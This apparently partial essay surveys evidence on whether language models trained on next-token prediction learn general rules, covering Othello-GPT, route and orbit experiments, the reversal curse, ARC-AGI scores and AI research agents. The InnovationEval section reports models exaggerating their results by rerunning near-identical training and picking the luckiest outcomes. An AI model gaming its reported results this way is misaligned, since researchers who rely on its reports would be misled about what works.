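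Dario Amodei is more optimistic about scaling. He has held since 2017 that the main requirements are computation, a large and varied body of data, and a training objective that scales. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he said that reinforcement learning was showing steady gains like those from pretraining, and that a lack of continual learning might not be a barrier. Amodei has a financial interest in the answer because his company, Anthropic, sells language models, but Sutskever and LeCun also run companies that depend on their own views being right.

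In a survey of AI researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result contradicts the impression that experts agree with the leading companies, but it is weak evidence about next-token prediction in particular. Respondents could have read "current approaches" as including or excluding reinforcement learning and tools, and they answered before most of the recent progress in reasoning models and agents.

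### What reinforcement learning, tools and memory change

In *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) argue that post-training only refines a model's behaviour, because the underlying architecture still predicts tokens. But an architecture doesn't determine what a model learns. The same network can learn to imitate text or to win at a game, depending on how developers train it. Qureshi and colleagues themselves cite a case in which a better procedure overcame an apparent limit. GPT-4's success rate on a number puzzle rose from 4% to 74% when software let it explore several lines of reasoning, evaluate them and backtrack.

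Reinforcement learning weakens the arguments about compounding errors and shortcuts. The model trains on its own attempts, including its mistakes, and can earn a reward by correcting an error. In the path-finding task, it could write the route backwards before answering, and training would reinforce this method over guessing. However, reinforcement learning can reward the method only if the model already tries it occasionally, so gaps left by pretraining can mean that it needs much more compute.

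Tools give a model some contact with the world, or at least with a computer that doesn't depend on the model's guesses. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that tools, search and external memory make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". They may be right if knowledge requires a belief that the system has justified for itself. But a model that runs a calculation is more likely to be correct than one that guesses the result, and AGI in the broad sense requires reliable results, whether or not the process behind them counts as knowledge.

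The Ingenia Theorem covers every learning method, so none of these additions affects it. If it applied to human behaviour, it would rule out reinforcement learning too. Guerzhoy's objection to the theorem is equally general, so the theorem gives no more reason to doubt these systems than to doubt a base model.

Memory only partly addresses Sutton's point about continual learning. An agent can save notes and look them up later, which works well for a customer's preferences or the cause of a recurring fault. Notes are less helpful for skills that are hard to put into words, and they take up room in the model's context whenever the agent looks them up. Developers can instead retrain the model on records of its work, but new training can damage older skills. Frequent retraining might still be good enough for many jobs, and whether it is practical would then depend partly on its cost.

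Sutskever's claim about generalisation is the hardest to answer by adding components. Reinforcement learning can supply more practice, but developers must still train each skill separately unless practice on some tasks improves performance on unfamiliar ones. Next-token prediction alone does not show whether this transfer occurs, so the disagreement depends on how much of it experiments find.

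## Experiments on whether language models learn general rules

A model that answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59 may have memorised the answer, combined partial rules that work for two-digit numbers, or learned a procedure that works for numbers of any length. One right answer can't show which. A model that only memorised sums will fail on new two-digit sums. A model that uses partial rules will get those right but fail when the numbers get longer or the problem changes in some other way, while a model that learned a general rule will still succeed. Researchers can also edit a model's internal activity to find out which method it uses.

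### The board inside Othello-GPT

*MetaOthello* (2026) uses "world model" to mean an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues looked for one in a small language model trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and each move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line. The model, Othello-GPT, saw only lists of moves, not the rules or the board. After it trained on 20 million random games, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

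Memorising doesn't explain this. The team trained another copy after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues looked for the board in the model's internal activity by training a probe, a small separate network that uses this activity to predict what is on each square. The probe misidentified the contents of about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained model. The team then altered the activity until the probe predicted a different disc on one square. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

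*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats an objection that a complex probe might compute the board by itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely answered this by showing that a much simpler, linear probe can read the board if it labels discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) added a stricter baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped, which is easier to infer from the moves. The linear probe was 99% accurate and closed 92% of the gap between that baseline's accuracy and a perfect score.

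Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including Qwen2.5. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 3% and 6%. Earlier training on ordinary text usually didn't help, and it often made the results worse when the models were trained on few games.

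Representing the board accurately doesn't show that the model learned the general flipping rule. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if someone has just played A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron does not apply this pattern elsewhere on the board. Short rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. Switching off the neurons for a particular pattern mainly harmed predictions of moves that were legal because of that pattern, but many of those predictions were still correct, so the model must also have other methods.

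The network's design may encourage local rules. A person updates the board after each move, but Othello-GPT has to rebuild it from the list of moves each time. This is because the model completes its board only in its later layers, and the early layers that process the next move can't use the result. It seems to rebuild the board using many partial rules that together cover almost every position.

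*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board, but disputes the AI researcher Andrew Ng's inference that language models therefore understand the world. This position seems right, because the experiment refutes the claim that next-token prediction can only learn surface patterns, but it covers only one small, fully specified world.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

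Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether models could learn a street map from directions alone. They generated routes between intersections in Manhattan and trained one model on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. For new pairs of start and destination, 96 to 99% of the models' routes followed real streets. The first model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

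The team then tested whether the models' knowledge was coherent. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same onward directions. On a measure of this, a true map scores 100%, while the first model scored 10% and the third 50%. The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with another legal one. The table shows how many routes were still valid when the replacement was chosen at random.

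| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The first model's training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of routes would include one. Nearly a third of the routes failed, which suggests that a single detour usually made a route fail.

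The map that the team drew from the third model's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Adding random errors to correct directions at the same rate produced a far more accurate map, so occasional slips did not cause these flaws. But this model coped well with detours, so an incoherent map doesn't always make a model fragile. The coherence test also counts any turn with a probability of at least 1%, including mistakes that the model would seldom make.

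The robust third model had 17 times as many parameters as the first and 39 times as many training tokens, so each pass through its data took about 660 times as much computation. Size alone was not enough to make a model robust. The second model was as large as the third and had over a third as much data, but it handled detours no better than the first. Random walks probably helped because they trained the model to continue from places that a shortest route would never pass through.

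The team also gave seating puzzles to language models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the seating, but it scored only 21% on a coherence test. This test used pairs of clue sets that left the same seatings possible, and checked whether the model accepted the same further clues after each set.

### Planetary orbits and the missing law of gravity

Predicting where a planet will go doesn't require knowing why it moves. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravity, in which the force between a sun of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at distance r is

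F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to falling objects and tides, which ellipses don't explain.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model trained on orbits would learn something like Newton's law. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, recorded as lists of positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

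Their test relies on the fact that a small set of examples never determines the rest. A learner has to fill the gap with assumptions, and its guesses reveal what it assumed. Suppose the force on a planet is 8 units at a certain distance from its sun. Someone who assumes Newton's law will predict 2 units at twice the distance and 0.5 at four times the distance. Someone who assumes that force falls in proportion to distance will predict 4 and 2. The test for gravity had these steps:

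1. Train the model further on the strength of the force at points along thousands of orbits.
2. Have it predict the force at other points. A planet's path reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, so the team included two known forces from each test orbit in the training data. Within an orbit, only the distance then mattered.
3. Use a program to search for a short formula that reproduces the model's predictions from the two masses and the distance.
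4. Repeat the search on five samples of solar systems.

If the model had assumed Newton's law, the search should have found it every time. Instead, it found a different wrong formula for each sample. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple program that received the true masses and positions passed the same test on all five samples, so the examples contained enough information.

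A formula search returns a formula even when no simple one fits the predictions, so the five formulas do not show that the model learned five laws. But the model clearly did not fill the gaps according to Newton's law.

In a similar test with Othello, Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained models on a few examples. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. The transformer (the type of network used in most language models) scored 0.70 after training on Othello games and 0.71 without it, so training on the games didn't help. When the team trained models to reconstruct the board, the models often produced a wrong board that had the same legal next moves as the right one. This complicates the earlier results, because it suggests that a model can contain a usable board and still not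 rely on it when it learns a new task.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the orbit model's failure to its set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the model started training with no information about which bins were close together. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, it had learned only a blurred map of space. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

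Their model then learned ellipses rather than forces. When it could see 100 earlier positions, its internal activity encoded the size and shape of the orbit almost perfectly. It encoded the force almost perfectly only when the team let it see just two positions. The reason lies in the equation of motion:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

With two positions, the acceleration is the only unknown, so the model has to work out the effect of gravity. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which also gave more accurate predictions.

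So the same kind of network can learn either description, and training on prediction alone doesn't favour the deeper one. However, Liu and colleagues limited the context to two positions because they already knew Newton's law, and a scientist looking for an unknown law wouldn't know what to restrict. They also looked for the force inside the model and did not repeat the original test of how it handles a new task.

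Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of their test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. It was not told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. The models' training data certainly included Newton's law, so they either failed to recognise where it applied or failed to carry out the calculation. The test covered only five solar systems, and writing a program to fit the numbers would be a more natural way to solve it.

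### Familiar tasks with altered details

Because researchers can't control language models' training data as easily, they often alter a familiar task and check whether the skill carries over. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) changed the assumptions behind tasks such as arithmetic. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. A model with a general method for adding and carrying should get both right. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the study tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 such tasks.

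The models did substantially worse on the altered versions, even when the researchers asked them to reason step by step. GPT-4 usually passed a simple check that it had understood the new conditions, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The models still mostly did better than chance, which pure memorising would not explain. The gap shows that their skill depended heavily on practice with the usual version, but it doesn't by itself show that they have no general method, because people would also make more mistakes in base 9.

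*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) made smaller changes. The Apple team turned 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a popular test, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Changing the names had little effect on most models' accuracy, but changing the numbers lowered it more. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the range for the new versions, although the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Some of the original problems had perhaps leaked into the training data, which would explain the higher scores.

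Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the variation in scores between the 50 sets as a sign of weak reasoning. The best and worst scores differed by over 12 percentage points for one model and about 15 for another. This is weak evidence, because chance alone could produce gaps that large. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of 4 points, so its best and worst scores on 50 sets could easily differ by 18 points.

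Adding an irrelevant clause had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points. The smallest fall was 17.5 points, for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

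The team concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The models may instead have treated the extra clause as relevant because the details in school problems nearly always are. That would still be a failure to judge what matters, rather than a failure of arithmetic. A later examination of a model's internal activity supported this explanation.

### Facts that models learn in only one direction

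In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a failure they called the reversal curse. They trained GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts, such as who had directed a film that didn't exist. If the training sentence gave the director's name first, the models could complete the sentence when given the name, but they almost never gave the right name when asked who had directed the film. They assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

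The cause is probably the training task. A sentence of the form "A is B" trains the model to predict B after A, but nothing in that step makes A more likely after B. Models can usually reverse the sentence when it is in the prompt, so they can make the inference but don't apply it to what they store during training.

Berglund and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence, because far more text mentions a celebrity such as Tom Cruise than his mother, and people would also struggle to name a celebrity from a parent.

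A 2025 study by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same contrast in a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which generalised better from facts in its prompt than from facts it had been trained on. Having a model write out the implications of the training facts, and adding these to the training data, reduced the problem. Another remedy is to train on text in both directions, which roughly doubles the number of training tokens. Both workarounds require extra data and computation.

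### Apple's puzzles and the dispute over them

A general rule should also work on longer problems. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking*, with reasoning models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 moves for 5 disks and 1,023 for 10.

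Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but past a certain size both kinds failed completely. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in that puzzle, but failed within about five moves in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle in training.

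Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy soon published a reply, with Claude as co-author. It made three main points:

- The solutions to large Tower of Hanoi puzzles are too long for the models' output limits, and some models said that they were stopping for that reason.
- The larger river puzzles have no solution. With a boat for three, six or more pairs can't cross under the rules, so the test counted models as failing when they couldn't do the impossible.
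- When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, the models wrote correct ones.

Lawsen later described the reply as a joke and acknowledged that it contained mistakes. Its point about the river puzzles is correct, but it doesn't explain failures on the small ones, which can be solved. The output limit explains failures only on the largest towers. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 10 disks takes around 10,000 tokens, well within Claude's limit of 64,000, while the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000. The models' accuracy collapsed before 13 disks, though their reasoning also used some of the available tokens.

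Scoring only complete solutions also makes the collapse look more sudden, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued about other tests. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve the 5-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, in 73% of attempts, but the 8-disk puzzle, which takes 255, in only 8%. However, the scoring can't explain why the amount of reasoning shrinks.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles in July 2025. Models still had trouble at about 8 disks when asked for only a few moves at a time, so output limits were not the whole explanation. When the researchers used only solvable versions of the river puzzle, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. With a large enough boat, even a large puzzle is fairly easy because the solution repeats a simple pattern, so a puzzle's size is a poor measure of its difficulty.

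### Methods that models use internally

Tests of behaviour can't always distinguish a general rule from a good set of partial ones, so researchers have also traced the calculations inside models. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another calculated from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the team asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one, which the network had not used.

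These rules are partial, but they apply to more than one kind of question. The part of the network that handled "6 plus 9" was also active when the model worked out the year a journal volume appeared. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models use a different method, representing numbers as points on a helix and adding them by a kind of rotation. This is closer to a general procedure, although the models were small and the team tested numbers only up to 99.

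Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence of planning. Given a line of verse that ended in "grab it", the model activated the word "rabbit" before it began the next line, then wrote a line that led up to it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. Bachmann and Nagarajan had shown that next-token training can fail to teach planning, but in this case it did teach it, at least over one line.

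Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, used similar methods to explain why irrelevant clauses cause mistakes. They studied Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, and found four stages in how it solves a word problem:

1. By layer 22, the names and objects in the story have faded from the part of the model's activity that produces the answer, while the arithmetic operations remain.
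2. By layer 36, the model has settled on a plan, such as "subtract twice, then multiply".
3. At layer 40, it fills in the numbers.
4. By the last layer, it has calculated the answer.

Qu and Gomes looked for the planning stage using pairs of problems that differed by one step. They gave the model a worked solution without that step, then replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from the shorter problem. If the substituted activity contained the shorter plan, the model should treat the solution as complete. The effect was weak at layer 30 and strong at layer 36.

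An irrelevant clause disrupted the model's planning stage. Qu and Gomes identified a small group of components that worked against the wrong plan, and strengthening them corrected 51% of the mistakes the clause caused. Disabling them made the model fail on ordinary problems that it normally solved. The model has an orderly method with one unreliable stage, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it only matches surface patterns. The main experiments cover one model from 2024, but Qu and Gomes found signs of the same stages in two smaller models.

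### Which failures have shrunk

The largest improvements have come on problems where a model can write out intermediate steps. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found in 2024 that o1 was much better than earlier models at rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But o1 still did better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, so next-token prediction still influenced its performance, though less than before.

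In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant used a small language model to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They asked the model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The researchers supplied the procedure and divided up the task, so the result shows that a system can apply a rule reliably over a very long series of steps, but not that the model could discover the rule.

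The reversal curse has been more persistent, because it concerns what a model stores in its parameters during training, and extra reasoning can't easily retrieve a fact that the model can recall only in the opposite direction. Irrelevant clauses still misled the Llama model that Qu and Gomes tested. Nobody seems to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on irrelevant clauses, the base-9 tasks or the orbit test, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown. Their success at software and mathematics makes it unlikely that they fail as badly as the models of 2023 did, but developers can also give models a great deal of practice in those subjects.

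## How models perform on problems unlike their training data

A model can score well by training on similar problems without generalising well, so a fair test of generalisation needs problems that developers couldn't prepare it for. Chollet designed such a test, based on the difference between having a skill and being able to acquire a new one. A chess program, for example, plays chess very well but can't use that skill to learn draughts.

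### Coloured grids with a new rule each time

In each puzzle in Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after", and has to complete one more pair. In one of the public training puzzles, the "before" grids have green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. In the "after" grids, the black cells inside the loops have turned yellow. Most people see the rule almost at once. The next puzzle has a different rule, so memorising this one doesn't help. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object.

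Making language models larger hardly improved their scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles at first. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o, released four years later, scored 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% at about $20 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. With 172 times as much computation, which would cost about $3,400 per puzzle at the same rate, o3 scored 87.5%. ARC Prize later raised its cost estimates roughly tenfold.

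The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on context. Chollet and colleagues reported that a later version of o3 scored only 3% on it. By the end of that year, the best competition entry had reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%, but ARC Prize put its cost at $2.20 per puzzle. A year later, four competition teams passed 85% and the winner scored 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

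Competition entries must run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an openly available language model. Several agents wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another agent revised the answers. The run took twelve hours on four L4 GPUs, which use about 3.5 kilowatt-hours in that time at their rated 72 watts each. Other systems are far less efficient, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that efficiency could differ more than a thousandfold between systems with similar accuracy.

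### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures learning by action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level.

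People who gave up don't count towards the baseline, so a score of 100% is well above what a typical person achieves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

When the test came out, the leading models scored under 1%. The table shows some later results on ARC Prize's standard setup and on an adapted setup that uses a developer's own tools for managing memory.

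| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | – |

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that the test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long record and continues from the summary. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

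These settings gave the model no information about the games. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted such general-purpose settings if testers report them along with the cost. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person doesn't forget a plan after every move. But the standard setup is also useful, because it tests whether a model can decide what to write down.

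Memory affected GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 more than the amount of reasoning did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% on the standard setup with reasoning effort at the maximum. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different setups.

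Astra's run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, and its run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the smaller amount would have bought about 1,470 human attempts. The gap in energy is probably larger than the gap in cost. A 20-watt brain uses about 3.3 watt-hours per game. ARC Prize doesn't report Astra's electricity use, but if 1% of the $18,817 paid for electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the run used about 1,900 kilowatt-hours, as much as human brains use in 560,000 attempts. Astra almost certainly used far more energy than people do to learn a game, though it needed fewer moves.

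### Practice on similar puzzles

The ARC test puzzles are secret, so a model can't have memorised their answers, but it could have trained on thousands of similar ones. Under Chollet's definition, a system that needed more training is less intelligent. OpenAI trained o3 on most of the public training puzzles. Gemini 3's training data evidently included a lot of ARC material too, because ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning used the test's colour for each digit when the prompt contained only digits.

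The low first scores on each new version of ARC-AGI are further evidence that success on one kind of puzzle doesn't automatically carry over to the next. But part of the drop on ARC-AGI-3 came from the lack of memory, so those scores make the problem look worse than it is.

With the adapted setup, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This doesn't settle the matter, because action efficiency counts only the moves within a game, not how many similar games Astra had practised on beforehand. Human testers had presumably played other games too, but a developer can give a model far more practice than any person gets.

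Still, Astra had to work out how each hidden game worked. It kept notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation that it made up as it played. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added programs for combat and for moving guards. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. This is much closer to using a world model than what the orbit model did, since that model's force predictions followed no consistent law. Marcus has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he felt vindicated but said that nobody knew how robust the ability was.

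Practice on similar puzzles weakens the case for broad generalisation but doesn't remove it. The ARC results are good evidence that a model can quickly learn a small world with fixed rules and a definite goal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence, and ARC Prize does not consider Astra an AGI. Outside the benchmark, there is some evidence from GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed a randomised challenge in the card game Slay the Spire 2. The game came out after the model's training data ended, but that data surely covered the original Slay the Spire.

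### A theorem that nobody had proved

An open mathematical problem is a stricter test of whether a model is relying on memorisation, because no proof exists to memorise. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture says, roughly, that waves are much less concentrated when averaged over a short period than they can be at a single moment. For example, a circular ripple that closes in on its centre becomes very tall there, but only for an instant.

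The proof also settles two other central problems, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle, and mathematicians did not settle its three-dimensional case until 2025. The models found the proof on 18 October and translated it the next day into Lean, which checks every step, so an argument that merely sounded convincing would have failed. OpenAI published the proof and its Lean translation in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

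The theorem shows that language models can produce new knowledge, rather than only repeat what people have already written. The models had a great deal of earlier work to build on, including a proof by Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang of the case with two spatial dimensions. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, but they read far less of it than a model does, so the theorem does not show that a model learns mathematics as efficiently as a person.

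Models have reportedly solved other open problems, which suggests the result was not just luck. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 1970s problem about networks. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Few physics arguments have been formalized in Lean, but experts can check a derivation line by line.

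A business plan can't be checked the way a proof can, and its mistakes may take years to show. Developers can also try many mathematical problems and publish only the solutions. This doesn't make a proof less valid, but it makes a list of solved problems a poor guide to how often models solve problems chosen in advance.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which Epoch AI set two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the problem of inventing a way to improve a language model after pretraining. Human researchers had recently published a good method, self-distillation policy optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

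On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%. Most of that 15% seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to the full report by Owen (2026).

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and picking the luckiest outcomes. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A researcher using such an agent would have to check all of its work, which would take up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

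Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better, but still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Having the idea was therefore only part of the difficulty, since these models lacked the skill to get a known idea to work.

InnovationEval covers one invention, and it compares the models with a human success that Epoch AI selected afterwards. Most researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably not have invented that method either. METR (2026) points to a similar weakness in other benchmarks of AI research, most of which have no human baseline or one based on only 8 or 40 hours of work. InnovationEval is good evidence that these models couldn't reliably match a strong research result, but it doesn't show how they compare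 with a typical researcher.

### Open research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects rather than on the search for a better score. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and money for GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

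The reviewers rejected both agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all of the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors', but they dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would work. One reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap".

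Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so more money would not have helped. They had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. Unlike the models in InnovationEval, they did not inflate their results.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, but the faults were serious enough that bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. The study covered only two questions, which is too few to estimate a success rate. A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol on one question produced nearly all the same failures. But stronger models came out soon afterwards, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test some of them.

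### Ordinary work

Epoch AI has also tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the marking criteria. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

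A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can replace 65% of a worker, because someone still has to find out what is wrong with the rest of the work. But correcting a draft may be much quicker than writing it, so a model can save time well before it meets the employee standard. The tasks also come from one small research organisation, which may be unusually demanding.

Models perform unevenly even across technical fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar profile. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 on the software index.

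### Why the results are so uneven

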